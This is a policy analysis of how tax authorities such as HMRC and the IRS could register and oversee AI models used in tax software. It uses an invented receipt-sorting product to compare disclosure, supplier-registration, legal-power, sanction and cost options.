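A tax authority could copy the arrangement fairly easily. The model provider would submit one file for each snapshot, and Tallybrook's entry in the register would cite the file's number. If 300 listed products used the same snapshot, officials would read one document instead of 300 second-hand descriptions of the snapshot. The file would not show whether the model can distinguish staff travel from client entertainment, so the vendor would still have to test that.

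The file's weak point is that it would be voluntary. The FDA refers to the "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful. Innolitics expects some model providers to see it as a way to attract health care customers. That is possible where the customers are large and cannot sell anything without the FDA's permission. Makers of receipt sorters, who each spend a few thousand dollars a year, are less attractive. An authority could offer an incentive, such as a shorter form for any product whose model has a file, which would give vendors a reason to prefer those models.

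### Listing the model provider separately

An authority can require the model provider to register too, so that it doesn't have to ask vendors about the model. China has the most developed example. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A company whose application only calls a filed model goes through a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. The application must display its model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, there were 302 filed services and 105 registered applications.

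A Chinese version of Tallybrook might fall outside these rules, since a category label on a receipt hardly influences public opinion. If it were covered, its vendor would give the filing number and would not have to describe the training data, because the regulator would already have the model provider's answers. A tax register could adopt this division, which puts each question to the company that knows the answer. The content of the Chinese assessment would be less useful to copy, because much of it concerns whether the output contains prohibited material rather than whether it is accurate.

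US insurance regulators have been moving towards a similar arrangement, starting with contracts. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that expects insurers to check the AI they buy and to seek contract terms that provide for audits and cooperation with regulators' inquiries. One of the association's working groups has since proposed a framework under which companies that supply data and models to insurers would register directly with state regulators.

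The proposal focuses on models used to set prices and decide whom to insure, so the suppliers it is aimed at mostly know they are selling to insurers. If a tax authority copied it, the specialist company that sold Tallybrook a receipt-reading service would be an obvious candidate for registration, but the company that trained the underlying general-purpose model might never have considered its use in tax.

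FedRAMP shows that model providers will submit to outside examination to win a customer they want. A cloud company that hopes to sell to US government agencies submits its own service for FedRAMP security certification, and in August 2025 FedRAMP began to give priority to AI services. Certification would show a tax authority that the servers handling Tallybrook's receipts had passed a demanding security examination, which is relevant to the questions HMRC and the Australian tax office already ask. It would not show whether the model files restaurant bills correctly. Tallybrook's vendor would also have to make sure that it was using the certified version of the service, because a company may sell both a government version and an ordinary one.

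### How EU financial regulators follow technology suppliers

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers in the EU to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report it to their regulators. For services that support important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors those services depend on.

The European supervisory authorities combine these registers to find suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and place them under direct oversight. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. An overseer can inspect a critical supplier and request information from it. If the supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide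 turnover, for up to six months.

A small bank that pays its staff through Tallybrook would record Tallybrook's vendor as a supplier. If the bank treated payroll as an important function, the model provider might also appear as a subcontractor. The register would show who supplied the service but not which model it used. The overseers would be interested in outages and security, not in whether an employee's question about sick pay had gone to the wrong calculation.

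Still, of these arrangements, only the financial rules let regulators see that hundreds of banks depend on the same supplier, because every bank fills in the same form. No single bank can see this, and the supplier has little reason to announce it.

### One model behind many products

A model field in a software register would give a tax authority the same view. Take an invented register with 1,000 products:

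| Model named in the register | Products | Share of all returns filed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 35 per cent |
| Model A | 150 | 40 per cent |
| Model B | 150 | 10 per cent |
| Others | 100 | 15 per cent |

Models A and B are used in the same number of products, but four times as many returns depend on A. The authority can calculate this because it already knows how many returns are filed through each product. A model provider can count its customers' requests but does not know which of them contribute to tax returns.

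Sharing a model makes failures happen together without raising their average number. Suppose ten products each have a 2 per cent chance of being affected by a bad model change in a given year. If they use ten unrelated models, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one product is affected, and almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one model, there is a 2 per cent chance that all ten are affected at once, and otherwise none are. The average is 0.2 affected products a year in both cases. The shared model is worse for the authority because customers cannot avoid the fault by switching to a rival that also has it, and the helpline gets all the calls in the same week.

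Retiring a model is the clearest example of a shared failure, because it affects every product that still requests the model from the same host. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a tool for automating office tasks, that any workflow still calling those models would fail. Users of Snowflake's platform had faced the same problem with Opus 4 in May. Each company told its own customers, and nobody outside Anthropic could have listed all the products affected.

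If a register recorded which model each product uses, the authority that runs it could list the products affected by a model's shutdown in seconds. In October 2026, HMRC could have found every listed product that used GPT-4o and asked each vendor what it planned to do before 14 January. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so an authority could automate the search.

For other faults, the field shows the authority which vendors to ask, but it doesn't establish which products are affected. Two products can use the same snapshot with different instructions, and a change that makes one worse may not affect the other. If Tallybrook's customers complained in March about misfiled restaurant bills, the authority could find the 40 other products that use the same snapshot to sort receipts and ask their vendors to run a labelled test. It could skip products that use the snapshot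 only to answer questions about payslips. For this to work, the register would need to record each product's task as well as its model.

The register would also need to record who hosts each model. Ten products with ten different models could all stop working at once if one cloud company ran every model. Hosts also use different names for the same model, so officials would have to keep a list of equivalent names or they would undercount the products that share a model.

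The entry should also name the fallback, the model a product switches to when its first choice is unavailable. If most of the 150 vendors that rely on model A had chosen model B as their fallback, an outage at A would send their traffic to B within minutes. B might not have the capacity to handle it, and the authority would discover that two apparently independent groups of products depended on each other.

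## What can a register not reach or enforce?

A register can reach only software that needs the authority's permission to connect, so HMRC can't use one to control a general chatbot that people consult before they type in their figures. HMRC could probably ask vendors of registered software to name their models, but it would need new regulations to fine those that refused. Cutting off a vendor's connection also hurts the people who use its software. Registers cost money to run and to comply with, and users may trust a listing more than the checks behind it justify.

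### What HMRC can require by law

HMRC relies mainly on controlling access, because its terms of use do not create a legal relationship. Its one binding rule for vendors is in the *Delivery of Tax Information through Software (Ancillary Metadata) Regulations 2019*, which require a vendor to make sure that its program sends certain data about the software and the user's device each time a customer files. A vendor that fails to do so is liable to a £3,000 penalty, at most once a year for each program. HMRC also warns that it may block a vendor from its APIs if the data is still wrong after discussions.

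The regulations cover data on the "use and characteristics" of software, and the name of Tallybrook's model is arguably a characteristic. But HMRC can demand only the data it considers necessary to ensure that a delivery is authentic and secure. HMRC told Parliament in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Delivery of Tax Information through Software* (2019) that the data had "no bearing on the calculation and assessment of any tax". A model that sorts receipts affects the tax, so these regulations are a poor basis for asking about the model.

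HMRC might be able to make new regulations without a new Act. Section 135 of the *Finance Act 2002* lets it set conditions for electronic filing and standards of accuracy for the information filed. The House of Commons can annul such regulations but does not have to approve them first. A vendor could object that the section concerns how information reaches HMRC, not how a product generates it. HMRC could more easily defend a rule that each return must include the model's name than a demand for evaluation results.

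The accuracy power also puts pressure on the taxpayer when it should fall on the vendor. If a return falls short of the standard, regulations can treat it as never delivered, which would leave the taxpayer without a valid return even if the vendor's model caused the fault. The same section caps fines on the vendor at £3,000, which for Tallybrook, with 50,000 customers, is 6p per customer.

HMRC could add a question about AI to its terms of use now, without waiting for legislation, and legislate later if vendors ignored it. It followed the same order with the duty to send data about software and devices, which was already in the terms when HMRC made the 2019 regulations. HMRC justified those regulations as giving a clear legal basis and treating all vendors alike.

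### What Loving v. IRS means for software

In 2011 the IRS issued rules requiring paid tax return preparers to pass an exam, pay annual fees and take at least 15 hours of training a year. It expected the rules to cover between 600,000 and 700,000 people. Three preparers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in Loving v. IRS.

The IRS had relied on an 1884 law that lets the Treasury regulate "the practice of representatives of persons" before it. In *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al*, Judge Kavanaugh (2014) wrote that a representative is an agent who can legally bind someone else, whereas a preparer only helps the taxpayer. Practising before the Treasury ordinarily means taking part in an investigation or dispute, and there is no dispute when someone files a return. Congress had also passed specific penalties for preparers over the years, which would have been unnecessary if the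 IRS already had such broad power. The court left it to Congress to grant that power, and according to GAO, Congress had not done so by February 2026.

The opinion does not discuss software, but its reasoning suggests that the IRS could not use the 1884 law to license software companies, since Tallybrook's vendor is even less of a representative than a human preparer. That reasoning does not rule out conditions on the use of the IRS's own filing system. The 2011 rules would have stopped unqualified people from preparing returns for money at all, whereas a vendor that fails the IRS's e-file tests can still sell its program, and its customers can print their returns and mail them.

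Agencies disagree about how far those conditions can go. GAO's *Taxpayer Information* (2019) recommended that the IRS require all tax software vendors to follow a prescribed set of security controls. The IRS disagreed, generally citing a lack of clear authority over other companies' systems. GAO thought the IRS could act without a new law, but also suggested that Congress settle the matter for e-file providers, and repeated this in 2026. Meanwhile, 15 vendors, about a third of the total, were voluntarily following roughly 140 controls.

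An AI rule would probably meet the same objection. The IRS could fairly safely ask a vendor to name its model when applying for e-file access, because that information describes the product the IRS is admitting. Setting a minimum accuracy for sorting receipts would be riskier, because that work happens before a return exists. Courts also defer less to agencies than they did in 2014, when the IRS lost Loving even though the court still had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024.

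### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

The UK joined the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in December 2024. Article 14.17 of the agreement bars a member country from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The article covers only mass-market software and exempts software used for critical infrastructure.

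Most of what a register would want is not source code:

| Demand | Does Article 14.17 stand in the way? |
|---|---|
| Name of the model, its provider and its task | No |
| Error rate on a stated set of receipts | No |
| Notice that the vendor has changed the model | No |
| The vendor's written instructions to the model | Probably not, but the agreement does not define source code |
| The model's weights | Unclear, for the same reason |
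| The program's code, for a laboratory to review | Yes, if the software is mass-market and its owner is from another member |

The article in the last row would rule out a code review like the gambling regulators' for a Canadian or Japanese tax product. It would not protect a model owned by an American company, because the US is not a member of the agreement. Members may still require a company to modify its code to comply with the law. The e-commerce chapter that contains the article does not apply to government procurement, so an NHS hospital could still ask for code in a contract.

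The trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada goes further because its source-code article also covers algorithms expressed in the code. It lets regulators obtain both for a specific investigation or inspection. A standing demand on every vendor might not count as specific, but a request after complaints about one product probably would. Neither agreement gives an authority a good reason to avoid asking which model a product uses.

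### Sanctions short of delisting

According to Dodwell and colleagues, when a vendor breaks the terms of use, HMRC first works with it to fix the problem. If that fails, HMRC removes recognition from the product and refuses the vendor access to any other APIs until the vendor corrects the problem. Products that use the older XML route are harder to cut off because HMRC has to deny access one user at a time.

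Widely used products are the hardest to delist. Suppose HMRC cut off Tallybrook on 15 January, 16 days before the Self Assessment deadline, and a fifth of its 50,000 customers then filed late. At £100 each, their initial penalties would total £1 million, over 300 times the maximum fine on the vendor under the Finance Act 2002. HMRC could cancel the penalties, but it would first have to deal with 10,000 worried taxpayers. The vendor can predict this, so the threat of delisting is least convincing in January, when a faulty model could do the most damage.

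HMRC could use milder measures first:

| Measure | Effect on Tallybrook's existing customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice on the register entry | They can learn of the problem | Few people reread the entry after buying |
| No access to further HMRC services | None at first | Little pressure on a vendor that does not plan to expand |
| No new customers | None | Slow to hurt a vendor with a large customer base |
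| Order to switch off the receipt sorter | They sort receipts themselves but can still file | HMRC must check that the vendor has obeyed |
| Delisting after the deadline | They have time to move | The fault remains during the busiest weeks |

Switching off the receipt sorter is the best remedy because it stops the errors and leaves the fixed tax calculation running. HMRC could not do this remotely, since it controls the connection and not the product's features. It would have to order the vendor to switch the sorter off, then check from an ordinary customer account that it is off. Switching off the model would not work for a product that is useless without it.

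A ban on new customers looks technically feasible for products that use the APIs. Where an API needs a customer's authorisation, the customer signs in with HMRC and consents to the software's access, so HMRC could refuse new consents and keep existing ones. Such a ban would be appropriate if a vendor had failed to report a change of model but its product still seemed to work.

All these threats would be more credible if customers could leave easily. HMRC's terms already require vendors to let customers export their data, but Dodwell and colleagues found no common format for moving it between products. LITRG, a UK group that helps people on low incomes with tax, suggests in *Choosing Making Tax Digital software* that customers wait until the end of the tax year to switch, if possible. It also warns that some vendors may charge a continuing subscription for access to old records, which businesses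 must keep for at least five years after the January filing deadline. A standard export format would make switching easier and so help to enforce an AI rule.

A public alternative would help too. Zucker and Given (2026), in *IRS and private providers*, argue that the IRS has been lenient with software companies partly because it had no filing service of its own. They know of no case in which it penalised a vendor for inaccurate software. They want the IRS to revive Direct File, the free service it ran in 2024 and 2025, and to set up a team that could turn off a vendor's e-file access if its product persistently harmed taxpayers. They are campaigning for Direct File, but this argument is sound, because an authority can cut off a product more safely when its users have an alternative.

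HMRC, the UK tax authority, is making itself more dependent on the software vendors it might have to punish. It offers no software of its own for Making Tax Digital, the programme that requires digital records and quarterly reports. It also planned to close its free service for filing company accounts and tax returns after March 2026, which about 280,000 companies were using.

### Chatbots and automated logins

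HMRC's planned standards will cover products that connect to its systems through either the newer APIs or the older XML services, so they won't cover a general chatbot that only gives advice. Someone can still ask such a chatbot whether a restaurant bill counts as a business expense and rely on the answer when filling in a tax return.

Many UK tax returns do not involve a listed product. Dodwell and colleagues report that people filed more than 11 million Self Assessment returns for 2023–24, all but 304,000 of them online, and that just under half of online returns come through HMRC's own website. That is about five million returns on which a chatbot could have influenced the figures without any vendor's involvement.

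Making Tax Digital is reducing that number, because those who join must use commercial software. About 780,000 people were due to join in April 2026, and HMRC expects about 1.9 million more by April 2028. This would still leave about 4.5 million self-employed people and landlords outside the scheme. Even those who join can ask a chatbot first and enter its answer in Tallybrook. HMRC's 2026 policy papers on outside software give no estimate of how many taxpayers use chatbots this way.

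The same gap exists in health. Medical device law depends on what a manufacturer says its product is for, so it usually does not cover a general chatbot whose maker does not promote it for medical use. A patient can still describe chest pain to that chatbot and receive the kind of advice that would cause a specialised product to be regulated as a device.

HMRC does, however, prohibit many tools that log in as the user. In March, HMRC (2026) said that it does not support software that scrapes its web pages or operates them through an automated browser. On 27 May, HMRC (2026) explained that people may not share their sign-in details for any purpose, and that software may not ask for them on its own sign-in page. HMRC also bans software that signs in and simulates a person's behaviour, whether the software enters data or only reads it. The paper does not mention AI agents, but an agent that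 opened a browser and filled in a return on HMRC's website would fit this description.

HMRC's sanction falls partly on the taxpayer, because HMRC may block the account that a tool is using. It acknowledges that this could disrupt filing and leave people at risk of penalties. Detection is also likely to be uneven. An agent running on a distant server might stand out because the device and location are unfamiliar, but one running on the taxpayer's own laptop could be hard to distinguish from the taxpayer.

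The ban has not stopped established firms from using such tools. Ross Martin, a UK tax information service, reports that many accountancy firms use software to log into their HMRC accounts and copy client data into a single dashboard. HMRC accepts that some firms adopted these workarounds because its APIs did not provide the data they needed. It has promised greater clarity on safe automation later in 2026.

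This is some evidence that people bypass the official route when it does not meet their needs, but it does not show that they would do so because vendors had to answer a register's questions about AI. A short form naming the model would hardly change the product, so customers would have no reason to bypass the register. Expensive testing is more likely to give them one, because a vendor might drop its receipt sorter rather than pay for the tests.

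Suppose testing cuts the error rate of listed receipt sorters from 2 to 1.5 per cent, but some customers lose the feature and use a chatbot that gets 5 per cent wrong. If more than one in seven customers switched, total errors would rise. These figures are invented, but an authority could collect real ones before deciding how much testing to require.

Vendors could also move a model out of the register's reach without removing it. Tallybrook's vendor could put the receipt sorter in a separate app that never contacts HMRC and let customers import the results into the listed product as a text file, which many products already accept. If HMRC asked vendors only about models in the listed product, it would miss the app. HMRC could instead ask about any software the vendor supplies or recommends for preparing the figures, much as Dodwell and colleagues suggested for specialist tax tools. That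 would still not cover a chatbot the customer chose, although a listed product could ask customers whether they had used one.

### What it costs vendors and the authority

Disclosure costs little, but a labelled test has a large fixed cost. Labelling about 3,000 receipts would take accountants 200 hours, which would cost £8,000 at an assumed £40 an hour. That is 16p for each of Tallybrook's 50,000 customers, but £16 each for a rival with 500. Small vendors complained of a similar burden from the French cash-register certificate.

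Small vendors also suffer when rules change late. HMRC postponed Making Tax Digital for Income Tax from 2024 to 2026, after some companies had invested heavily in products for it. Dodwell and colleagues report that a few withdrew from the market or merged with others, and that small, innovative companies were particularly badly affected. Repeated delays to AI rules could do similar damage.

Exempting small vendors would save them money but leave their customers with less protection. HMRC refused to exempt them from the 2019 data rule because it wanted a fair market. It also expected the rule to have no significant impact on business. That was reasonable for data that software could collect automatically, but it would not be reasonable for a test that needs accountants. Instead of exempting small vendors, the authority could pay for one set of labelled receipts and let them all use it. The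 cost per vendor would fall sharply, though the authority would have to replace the set regularly.

The authority also needs staff. To spend one working day a year on each of almost 3,000 vendors, HMRC would need about 14 full-time officials. To review test results properly, at ten days per vendor, it would need about 136. HMRC would have to build up to these numbers. Only the largest vendors now have a dedicated relationship manager, though all can use a shared mailbox. Some vendors told Dodwell and colleagues that they struggled to get answers from HMRC even about tax law.

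Zucker and Given think a government filing service would make testing much cheaper. They estimate that without one, the IRS would need hundreds of employees to create test returns and work out the correct answers by hand. With Direct File, the IRS could generate a correct return for any scenario and compare other products' returns with it. This would work well for tax calculations, but people would still have to label the receipts.

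Understaffed authorities also let their rules go out of date. GAO found in 2019 that the IRS had not substantially updated its six standards for online tax software since 2010, and that one of them cited an obsolete form of encryption. A rule that named particular AI models or tests could go out of date much faster. The authority would do better to define in the rule what vendors must report, and to keep any list of approved tests in a separate document that it can revise easily.

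### When users take a listing as proof

HMRC's ban on the word "approved" applies only to vendors. LITRG's guide explains that compliant software can connect securely to HMRC's systems, but the same page later tells readers to find software "approved for Making Tax Digital". If specialists writing for the public make this mistake, ordinary users probably will too.

Users also have a reason to treat recognition as a guarantee. According to Dodwell and colleagues, if HMRC queries an error in a submitted return, the taxpayer will generally claim to have taken reasonable care by using HMRC-recognised software. Meanwhile, the vendor's standard terms disclaim liability for the calculation's accuracy. Dodwell and colleagues considered making vendors responsible for it but found no support for the change among the accountants and professional bodies they consulted. This evidence covers what people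 write and argue, but does not measure how many users believe HMRC has checked the sums.

Even simple facts on a register can be unreliable. HMRC's software finder lets people filter for free products, but LITRG understands that the filter relies on what vendors report and may be inaccurate. In the US, *The IRS Has Approved Potentially Ineligible Applicants to be Authorized e-File Providers* (2026), a report by the Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA, found a problem with admission itself. An unchecked claim that a model is 98.5 per cent accurate would deserve less trust than a "free" or "authorised" label, but could easily impress buyers more.

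A product can also pass an accurate test and still serve people badly. Zucker and Given distinguish "hard accuracy", getting the right result from the data entered, from "soft accuracy", guiding people to claim what they are entitled to. In the 2021 filing season, Americans who had missed a pandemic payment could claim it on their tax return, but many products made the option hard to find. Users of those products could miss the payment even if the software calculated every line correctly.

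The authority can reduce the risk of false assurance by limiting what it publishes and wording it carefully. Tallybrook's entry could read: "The vendor states that an AI model suggests categories for receipts. HMRC has not tested it. Check each category before you file." HMRC could keep the snapshot's name and the test results for its own staff until it had the means to verify them. Buyers would lose some information that might have helped them compare products, but officials could still use it to trace a fault.
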